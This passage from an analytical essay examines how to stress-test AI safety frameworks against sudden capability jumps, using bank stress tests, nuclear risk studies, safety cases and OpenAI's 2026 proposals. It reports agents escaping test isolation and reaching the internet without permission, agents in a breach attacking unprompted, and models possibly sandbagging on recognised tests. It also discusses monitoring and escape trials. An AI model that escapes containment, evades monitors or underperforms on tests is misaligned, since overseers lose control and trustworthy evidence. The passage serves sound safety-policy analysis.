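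Like those companies' precautions, the restrictions could then stay in place indefinitely unless ministers stated what evidence would be enough to lift them. The lack of defined risk thresholds is the first of the ten gaps the committee lists. Burnham has since set out four aims for an international agreement on AI, which include prompt incident reports and checks by independent experts, but not a power to stop a release.

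## Methods for testing a framework against capabilities nobody has yet seen

Rule-writers can work out how a rule would perform in hypothetical futures before the evidence arrives. The rubrics and Delphi studies that Alaga and colleagues describe collect opinions about a text, and a replay test covers only an incident that has already occurred. Planners and engineers in other fields examine possible futures with scenario stress tests, quantitative risk models and safety cases. European bank supervisors and American nuclear regulators used two of these methods shortly before a crisis, so we can compare their results with what happened next.

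### Scenario stress tests

A scenario stress test looks for conditions under which a plan fails, without first asking how likely those conditions are. *Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, 2002) describes a version that the research institute RAND developed for the US Army. Planners list the plan's assumptions, including unwritten ones. They then pick out those that are both load-bearing (the plan would have to change a lot if they were false) and vulnerable (something plausible could make them false during the plan's lifetime). For each, they choose a signpost, an observable event that would show the assumption failing, and decide what they could do to keep the assumption true and how to prepare in case it fails.

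Larch, the invented developer, might produce a list like this one.

| Assumption | How it could fail | Warning sign | Prepared response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each new model enters about one more practice network than the last | One model gains ten | A score more than two networks above the forecast | Keep the model on isolated servers until the filters work |
| Larch's tests find nearly everything a model can do | Users get better results with their own tools | An outsider beats Larch's score by two networks | Apply the safeguards for the higher score |
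| A model attacks only what a user tells it to attack | An agent breaks out of a test | Any connection the test did not allow | Stop the test and read the logs |
| The filters and the monitoring fail independently | One trick gets past both | A tester beats both with the same method | Limit hacking functions to vetted customers |
| Managers will hold back a finished model | A rival releases first | A required test is late, or someone relaxes a rule just before it applies | Let the outside auditor delay the release |

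A warning sign can't come from the thing in doubt. Larch can't use its own test scores to check whether its tests miss abilities, so the warning sign in that row has to come from outsiders. Someone with the authority to respond also has to be watching for the sign. OpenAI had the third row's warning sign in May 2026, when agents reached the internet without permission, but it had no prepared response that would have stopped the July tests.

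Assumptions often fail in combination. *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003) describes a method, now called robust decision making, in which an analyst uses a computer to test each plan against thousands of combinations of assumptions. The analyst then looks for a simple description of the combinations in which the plan does badly.

Larch can do a small version by hand to find out when a threshold of six networks would leave it with a dangerous model and no filters. It varies how many networks a new model gains over the last one and how many Larch's test misses. In the worst case, the previous model scored five, one below the threshold, so Larch has not started on the filters. The next model's true ability is then five plus the gain plus the number missed. Serious danger begins at ten, so the rule fails whenever the gain and the number missed add up to five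 or more. For example, it would fail if the model gained three networks and the test missed two, though neither would look alarming by itself.

If Larch lowered the threshold to three, the previous model could have scored at most two, and the two numbers would have to add up to eight. The lower threshold is therefore much more robust, but it would still fail if the jump were large enough.

Lempert and his colleagues applied their method to the conflict between economic growth and pollution in the twenty-first century. No fixed policy did well in every plausible future, but a target that governments could relax if it became too expensive did well in a much wider range of them. A safety framework could copy this by stating in advance which events will tighten or relax a requirement. Outsiders could check such a rule more easily than a revision written when the requirement is about to apply.

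### Choosing a rule by its regrets

After a stress test has shown where each rule fails, someone still has to choose between them. Suppose Larch is considering three rules: build filters when a model reaches the threshold of six networks, build them early, or hold back every new model until Larch has shown it is safe. Larch considers three futures. In the slow future, no model becomes dangerous for years. In the trend future, abilities grow as Larch expects. In the jump future, a single model goes far past the danger point.

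The table gives an invented loss for each combination of rule and future. One point stands for $10 million in lost sales, spending on safeguards, and harm to anyone. The number in brackets is the regret, which is how much worse the rule does in that future than the best available rule.

| Rule | Slow | Trend | Jump | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Act at the threshold** | 0 (0) | 4 (1) | 40 (32) | 32 |
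| **Act early** | 3 (3) | 3 (0) | 15 (7) | 7 |
| **Hold until shown safe** | 12 (12) | 10 (7) | 8 (0) | 12 |

Larch calculates each option's regret by subtracting the lowest loss in a column from the option's loss in that column. The lowest losses are 0 in the slow future, 3 on trend and 8 in a jump. Acting at the threshold loses 40 in a jump, so its regret there is 40 − 8 = 32. The minimax regret rule chooses the option whose largest regret is smallest, which is acting early, with a largest regret of 7. Larch did not need to estimate the probability of a jump to reach this answer.

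Someone who is willing to use probabilities can check whether the answer makes sense. Suppose the slow future has a 50% chance and a jump has probability p, which leaves 50% − p for the trend. The expected losses are:

- Act at the threshold: 0.5 × 0 + (0.5 − p) × 4 + p × 40 = 2 + 36p
- Act early: 0.5 × 3 + (0.5 − p) × 3 + p × 15 = 3 + 12p
- Hold until shown safe: 0.5 × 12 + (0.5 − p) × 10 + p × 8 = 11 − 2p

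Acting early has a lower expected loss than acting at the threshold when 3 + 12p is less than 2 + 36p, which is when p, the probability of a jump, is more than 1/24, or about 4.2%. Holding never has the lowest expected loss, because even if p were 50%, its expected loss would be 10, compared with 9 for acting early.

This break-even probability is often more useful than a forecast. Two managers who put the chance of a jump at 10% and 40% don't need to resolve their disagreement, because both should act early. A colleague who puts it at 1% should prefer to wait for the threshold, so the three of them know what they disagree about. The 4.2% depends on the chance of the slow future. If that chance is 80%, acting early is better only when the chance of a jump is above about 9.2%.

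The losses matter at least as much. If the loss from a jump under the threshold rule would be 400 instead of 40, acting early is better whenever the probability of a jump is above about 0.26%. If early filters work worse than Larch hopes, and the loss from a jump under the early-action rule is more than 20, the largest regret from acting early rises above 12 and holding becomes the minimax choice.

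Holding also looks better if it takes less time to show that a model is safe. OpenAI's hold on its largest planned reinforcement learning run in August 2026 is a rough example. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the company meanwhile used smaller training runs to check its safeguards and gather more evidence of alignment, meaning that the model behaves as its developers intend. The large run resumed within weeks. If Larch could halve the costs of holding in the slow and trend futures, to 6 and 5, the largest regret from holding would be 6, slightly less than from acting early. But Larch would then rely on evidence from smaller models to predict how a larger one behaves, and a jump could make that evidence irrelevant.

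Larch also has to decide whose losses to count. Suppose strangers bear most of the harm, so that in a jump Larch itself loses only 6 under the threshold rule, 5 if it acts early and 8 if it holds. Its largest regrets are then 1 for the threshold rule, 3 for acting early and 12 for holding, so Larch should wait for the threshold. A company and a regulator can therefore use the same method honestly and choose different rules.

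A stranger weakness of minimax regret is that adding an option nobody wants can change the choice between the others. Suppose Larch adds a fourth rule to the original table, to stop building models altogether, with losses of 30, 30 and 0. The best possible result in a jump is now 0 instead of 8. The largest regret from acting early rises to 15, while the largest regret from holding stays at 12, so the recommendation switches to holding even though neither rule has changed. An appraiser who uses minimax regret should therefore try adding and removing options, and distrust a recommendation that changes as a result.

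### What the 2010 bank stress tests left out

In July 2010 the Committee of European Banking Supervisors published a stress test of 91 banks. The test estimated whether each bank could survive a new recession and a fall in the value of some government bonds. A bank passed if its Tier 1 capital, roughly the owners' money available to absorb losses, would stay at or above 6% of its risk-adjusted assets. Allied Irish Banks and Bank of Ireland were among the 84 that passed, and the seven that failed had a combined shortfall of only €3.5 billion.

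Four months later Ireland agreed to an €85 billion rescue, largely because of the cost of supporting its banks. In March 2011 the Irish central bank ran a harsher test and found that the two banks needed another €18.5 billion between them. That test required banks to hold more capital, and the economy had worsened by then, so the two results are not directly comparable. Even so, the difference is too large for the first test to have been much use as a warning.

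The supervisors had left out two of the most important assumptions. They applied losses on government bonds only to those the banks held for trading, on the grounds that no European government would default, and they did not test whether depositors and other lenders would take their money out. In Ireland these dangers were connected. The state had guaranteed the banks' debts in 2008, so doubts about either the banks or the state spread to the other. Anglo Irish Bank, the source of the largest losses, was not in the test.

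Outsiders could see part of the problem at the time. In August 2010, Blundell-Wignall and Slovik pointed out in *The EU Stress Test and Sovereign Debt Exposures* that the test had ignored most of the banks' government debt because it was held outside their trading books. They could do this because most banks had published their holdings along with their results. Publishing the holdings was the most useful part of the exercise, because it let anyone who thought the official scenario too mild try a harsher one.

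The supervisors knew how to calculate bank losses, but they wanted to calm the markets, which gave them a reason not to publish a scenario in which a government defaulted. An AI company has a similar reason to avoid scenarios in which its monitoring fails or its managers break a promise. It would be better if outsiders chose at least some of the scenarios and the company published enough data for others to test their own scenarios.

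### Quantitative risk models

A stress test can show that a rule fails in some future, but it may not show how much harm would follow or how much a safeguard would help. Safety frameworks usually can't show this either. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) argue in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* that frameworks measure capabilities instead of risk, so nobody can tell how much the safeguards reduce the risk or whether they are sufficient. Murray and colleagues propose calculating the expected harm from a chain of events.

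Larch could start with ransomware gangs, which lock a company's files and demand payment. Suppose there are 20 gangs, each gang makes ten attempts a year, 1% of attempts succeed and each success does $2 million of damage. The expected loss is 20 × 10 × 0.01 × $2 million, or $4 million a year. The 1% is the product of the chances of success at each step of an attack. A gang might have a 20% chance of getting into the network, then a 25% chance of reaching the important files, then a 20% chance of locking them before anyone notices.

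Now suppose Larch's model makes each of those steps a quarter more likely to succeed. The chance of completing all three roughly doubles, from 1% to 2%. If the model also attracts ten more gangs, doubles the number of attempts per gang and raises the damage per success to $2.5 million, the expected loss is 30 × 20 × 0.02 × $2.5 million, or $30 million. Together, these moderate changes make the loss 7.5 times as high. If filters could bring the success rate back to 1%, they would save $15 million a year, which Larch can compare with their cost.

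Murray and colleagues estimated how AI could change the harm from nine types of cyberattack. They divided each attack into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hackers' methods. They used records of past attacks and expert review to estimate the harm without AI. They then asked how each number would change if attackers had a model that could solve tasks of a given difficulty on two hacking benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench.

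No formula connects a benchmark score to the success of real attacks, so the numbers have to come from people's judgment. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), a companion paper, describes how the researchers collect these estimates in a modified Delphi study, where each expert gives a best guess and a range for every number. Nine cybersecurity experts did this for one of the nine attack types. For the other eight, the researchers had AI models play the experts, and a human expert checked for implausible answers.

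The last step is to carry the uncertainty through to the result. A Monte Carlo simulation does this by picking a value for each factor from an expert's ranges, multiplying the values together and repeating this many times, which produces a spread of results instead of a single figure. Suppose experts are 90% sure that each of Larch's four factors is within a factor of two of the estimate. If their errors are independent, some cancel out, and under the usual assumption about the shape of the spread, the total is 90% likely to be within a factor of four, between $7.5 million and $120 million. But if the experts misjudge AI in the same direction on every factor, the errors multiply, and the range widens to between about $2 million and $480 million.

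In seven of the nine models, the AI systems of the time increased the expected harm. The increase seemed to come from more attacks in some cases and from more successful or damaging attacks in others. The researchers advise against using their exact figures for decisions, but argue that publishing them is still worthwhile because it lets experts see exactly where they disagree.

One objection is that this adds arithmetic to opinions without improving them. An earlier attempt, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), relied on 11 experts out of 20 invited. They thought that the models available then might improve a criminal group's chance of developing and deploying malware by 5–10%, and nobody has been able to check this against real attacks. Murray and colleagues also found that their experts disagreed much more about quantities, such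 as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, and that the spread grew as the benchmark tasks got harder. The estimates are therefore least reliable for the most capable models. The AI stand-ins expressed less uncertainty than the human experts and often predicted smaller increases, so the eight risk models that depend on them may understate the danger. But human experts greatly overestimated how much AI would help novices in the laboratory, so human estimates are not a safe standard either.

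A capability jump causes a different problem, because a new model can solve every task in the benchmark. Four months after the study appeared, Claude Mythos Preview solved every Cybench challenge that Anthropic gave it. A risk model based on Cybench produces the same estimate for Mythos Preview as for any later model, however much more capable. The researchers can switch to a harder benchmark, but then the experts have to make new estimates, and the new models will be in use in the meantime.

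All nine attack types also begin with a human attacker. Nobody asked the agents in the Hugging Face breach to attack anything, so the total would have left out that breach even if every estimate had been perfect. A risk model covers only the routes to harm that its makers thought of, but their sum can easily be mistaken for the whole risk.

### The reactor study and Three Mile Island

The nuclear industry faced these objections half a century earlier. In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the Reactor Safety Study, known as WASH-1400, directed by the engineer Norman Rasmussen. His team started from possible faults, such as a broken pipe, and drew a tree that branched according to whether each safety system worked. To estimate how often a system would fail, they traced its possible failures back to the pumps, valves and people it depended on. They concluded that a reactor core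 would melt about once in 20,000 years of operation.

In 1978 a review group led by the physicist Harold Lewis found that the method was sound but that the study had greatly understated its uncertainty. The Commission announced in January 1979 that it no longer considered the overall risk estimate reliable. Two months later, about half the core melted at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, though little radiation escaped.

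American commercial reactors had by then run for roughly 400 reactor-years. If the study's figure was right, the chance of at least one core melt in that time was about 2%. If the true rate was ten times higher, the chance was about 18%. Someone who had thought the two rates equally likely should have raised her probability for the higher one to about 90%. The single accident was strong evidence for the higher rate, but the study's figure could still have been right and the accident bad luck. The study had also examined only two reactors in detail, and Three Mile Island's design was different from both.

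The study did much better at identifying which accidents to worry about. Regulators had concentrated on the sudden break of a large cooling pipe, but Rasmussen's team found that small leaks, routine disturbances and human error contributed more to the risk. At Three Mile Island, a routine disturbance was followed by a small leak through a stuck valve. Operators then misread the situation and made it worse by turning down an emergency cooling system that was working. The team had not properly allowed for this kind of error. The study dealt mainly with people who failed to act, and barely covered trained people who took the wrong action for what seemed to them a good reason.

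For AI, this is a reason to trust the comparisons in a risk model more than its total. Murray and colleagues take nearly the same view of their own results. A company could reasonably use a risk model to decide whether to spend its next million dollars on filters or on security, but it should be much slower to conclude that an AI system is safe because the calculated loss is below some limit. Reactor engineers were also better placed to estimate a total, because they had failure records for many of their pumps and valves, and those parts didn't change within a few months the way AI capabilities can.

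### Safety cases

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Industries where accidents can kill people have long used safety cases. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed them for the most capable AI systems, on the principle that a developer should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy. A framework with thresholds sets out what a developer must do when a test gives a certain result, but in a safety case the developer must also explain why those actions are enough to make the system acceptably safe.

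Larch might write a case with these four parts.

- **Claim:** Larch can sell the model for the next six months without an unacceptable risk that criminals will use it to break into companies.
- **Argument:** The model can't break into realistic networks, so it would add little to what criminals can already do.
- **Evidence:** It entered two of 20 practice networks, and skilled outside testers with good tools did no better.
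- **Defeaters:** The model may have recognised the test and held back. New tools may make it more capable. Many small firms may have weaker defences than the practice networks.

A defeater is a reason to think the argument fails even if the evidence is accurate. Larch has to answer each defeater or admit that it remains a doubt. Larch could answer the last one by adding weaker networks to the test, but it would struggle to answer the first. Writing the defeaters down helps a reader more than a long list of test results, because it shows what the conclusion depends on.

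Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems*, sort arguments that a model is safe into four kinds. A developer can argue that its model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that controls would stop it, or that it can be trusted not to try. The fourth kind, which a developer might have to use for systems much more capable than people, relies on the advice of other AI systems that the developer has good reason to trust. Larch's case is an argument from inability, the easiest kind to make for a weak model because it needs no evidence about filters or about how the model behaves.

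### How a jump voids an argument from inability

Gradual improvement weakens an argument from inability a little at a time. If Larch's next model enters three networks instead of two, Larch can still make much the same argument, with less room for error. If the next model enters 14, the argument is false, and the earlier evidence is about a model Larch is replacing. Larch will also lack any precaution it skipped because the old model was too weak to need it.

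Larch then needs an argument from control, which requires filters and evidence that they work against a model of this ability. That could take months. Larch could save time by building and testing the controls while the argument from inability is still good enough, so that it has another argument ready if a jump in capabilities defeats the first. It should also state in every safety case what result would invalidate the argument. The EU's code of practice already asks companies to describe the conditions under which their argument would no longer hold.

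OpenAI's July tests show how an unwritten argument from inability can cause trouble. With its AI monitors off, the company relied on isolated computers to contain the agents. If staff had written a safety case, they would have had to claim that the agents could not get out. The compromise they found on 5 July would have been an obvious defeater for that claim, and staff would have had to explain why the claim was still true before resuming the tests. They might still have resumed with a poor explanation, but somebody would have had to sign it.

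The other arguments for trusting a model can also fail when capabilities jump. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that a model trained to work for long periods failed during limited internal use, in new ways that the existing pre-deployment tests had not captured. OpenAI suspended access, built new tests from the failures and added monitoring before restoring limited access. The earlier tests measured how models behaved on shorter tasks, and the new model had many more chances to do something unwanted, so the tests could have missed these failures even if they were run well. Good behaviour in such tests is a reason to trust a model only while its work resembles the tests.

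### OpenAI's proposal for training runs

In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026), OpenAI proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The company called full safety cases "an aspirational north star" and doubted that they could be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

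The documentation would cover three kinds of protection. Developers should find and repair training tasks that reward cheating, isolate the computers on which models train, and monitor what the models do. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* adds that they should keep agents' records in a form nobody can alter, and track whether models recognise they are being tested. OpenAI's guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning, not to the use of a finished model inside or outside the company. They therefore cover the stage the Preparedness Framework had covered least.

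The more interesting part of the proposal is how people would challenge the case. As the Chinese journalist 卜 explains in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, another employee would look for flaws in the argument and write a dissent with a separate estimate of the risk, and the training team would have to reply. A research leader, the head of safety and the chief scientist would then review the case, and any one of them could veto the run. OpenAI would also prepare a plan to pause every affected run as soon as someone found a problem that could void the case, such as a new security vulnerability. If nobody responded to a priority alert in time, the run would pause automatically.

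The dissent is a good idea because the people who write a safety case usually want it to succeed. The British air force learned this from its Nimrod patrol aircraft, one of which caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people aboard. The aircraft had a safety case, but *The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009) found that the people preparing it had assumed the aircraft was safe because the type had flown for more than 30 years, and had treated the work as paperwork. They missed the fire hazard that probably destroyed the aircraft. An AI developer that has trained many models without a disaster could make the same mistake, and its record would be weaker evidence of safety because each new model differs from earlier ones.

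OpenAI's dissenter and all three people with a veto would still work for OpenAI. The guidelines would give auditors and the company's safety committee access to the safety cases, which helps, but would not let an outsider stop a run. The commentator thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, would extend the veto to the board and some technical staff. He also worries about the proposal's reliance on lists, and doubts that following every item would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. This criticism is fair, because a developer could complete every item without showing that the measures together keep the risk acceptable, and OpenAI did not say how much risk would be acceptable. *Safety Cases*, a paper by Hilton, Buhl and colleagues from the UK's AI Security Institute, supports the approach but acknowledges open questions about how to construct the arguments.

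By 18 November OpenAI had begun using safety cases, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). It required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, and another before release. It had cut its frontier training off from the live internet and was having teams of its strongest models try to break out. These trials are good evidence that the isolation can hold existing models, but a much stronger model might still escape, so a jump in capabilities could invalidate this part of the safety case as well. The September guidelines partly address this by suggesting that, during training, developers use saved versions of the model to attack its own environment. This keeps the evidence up to date as the model improves, but each trial gives a model that might be able to escape a chance to do so.

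On 30 November, OpenAI proposed extending the idea to the whole industry. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that OpenAI wants developers to show they have sufficient safeguards before they build more powerful systems. The first limit would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. The proposal is close to Larch's third rule, to hold until shown safe, except that all competitors would hold at the same time, so a company that waited would lose fewer customers to rivals.

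OpenAI suggested comparing models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text, alongside other tests. Perplexity can still measure improvement after models reach a perfect score on a benchmark like Cybench. But further training can make a model much better at hacking without making it better at predicting ordinary text. Regulators who relied on perplexity alone could miss a jump like the one that surprised forecasters in spring 2026, so the choice of the other tests would matter more than perplexity itself.
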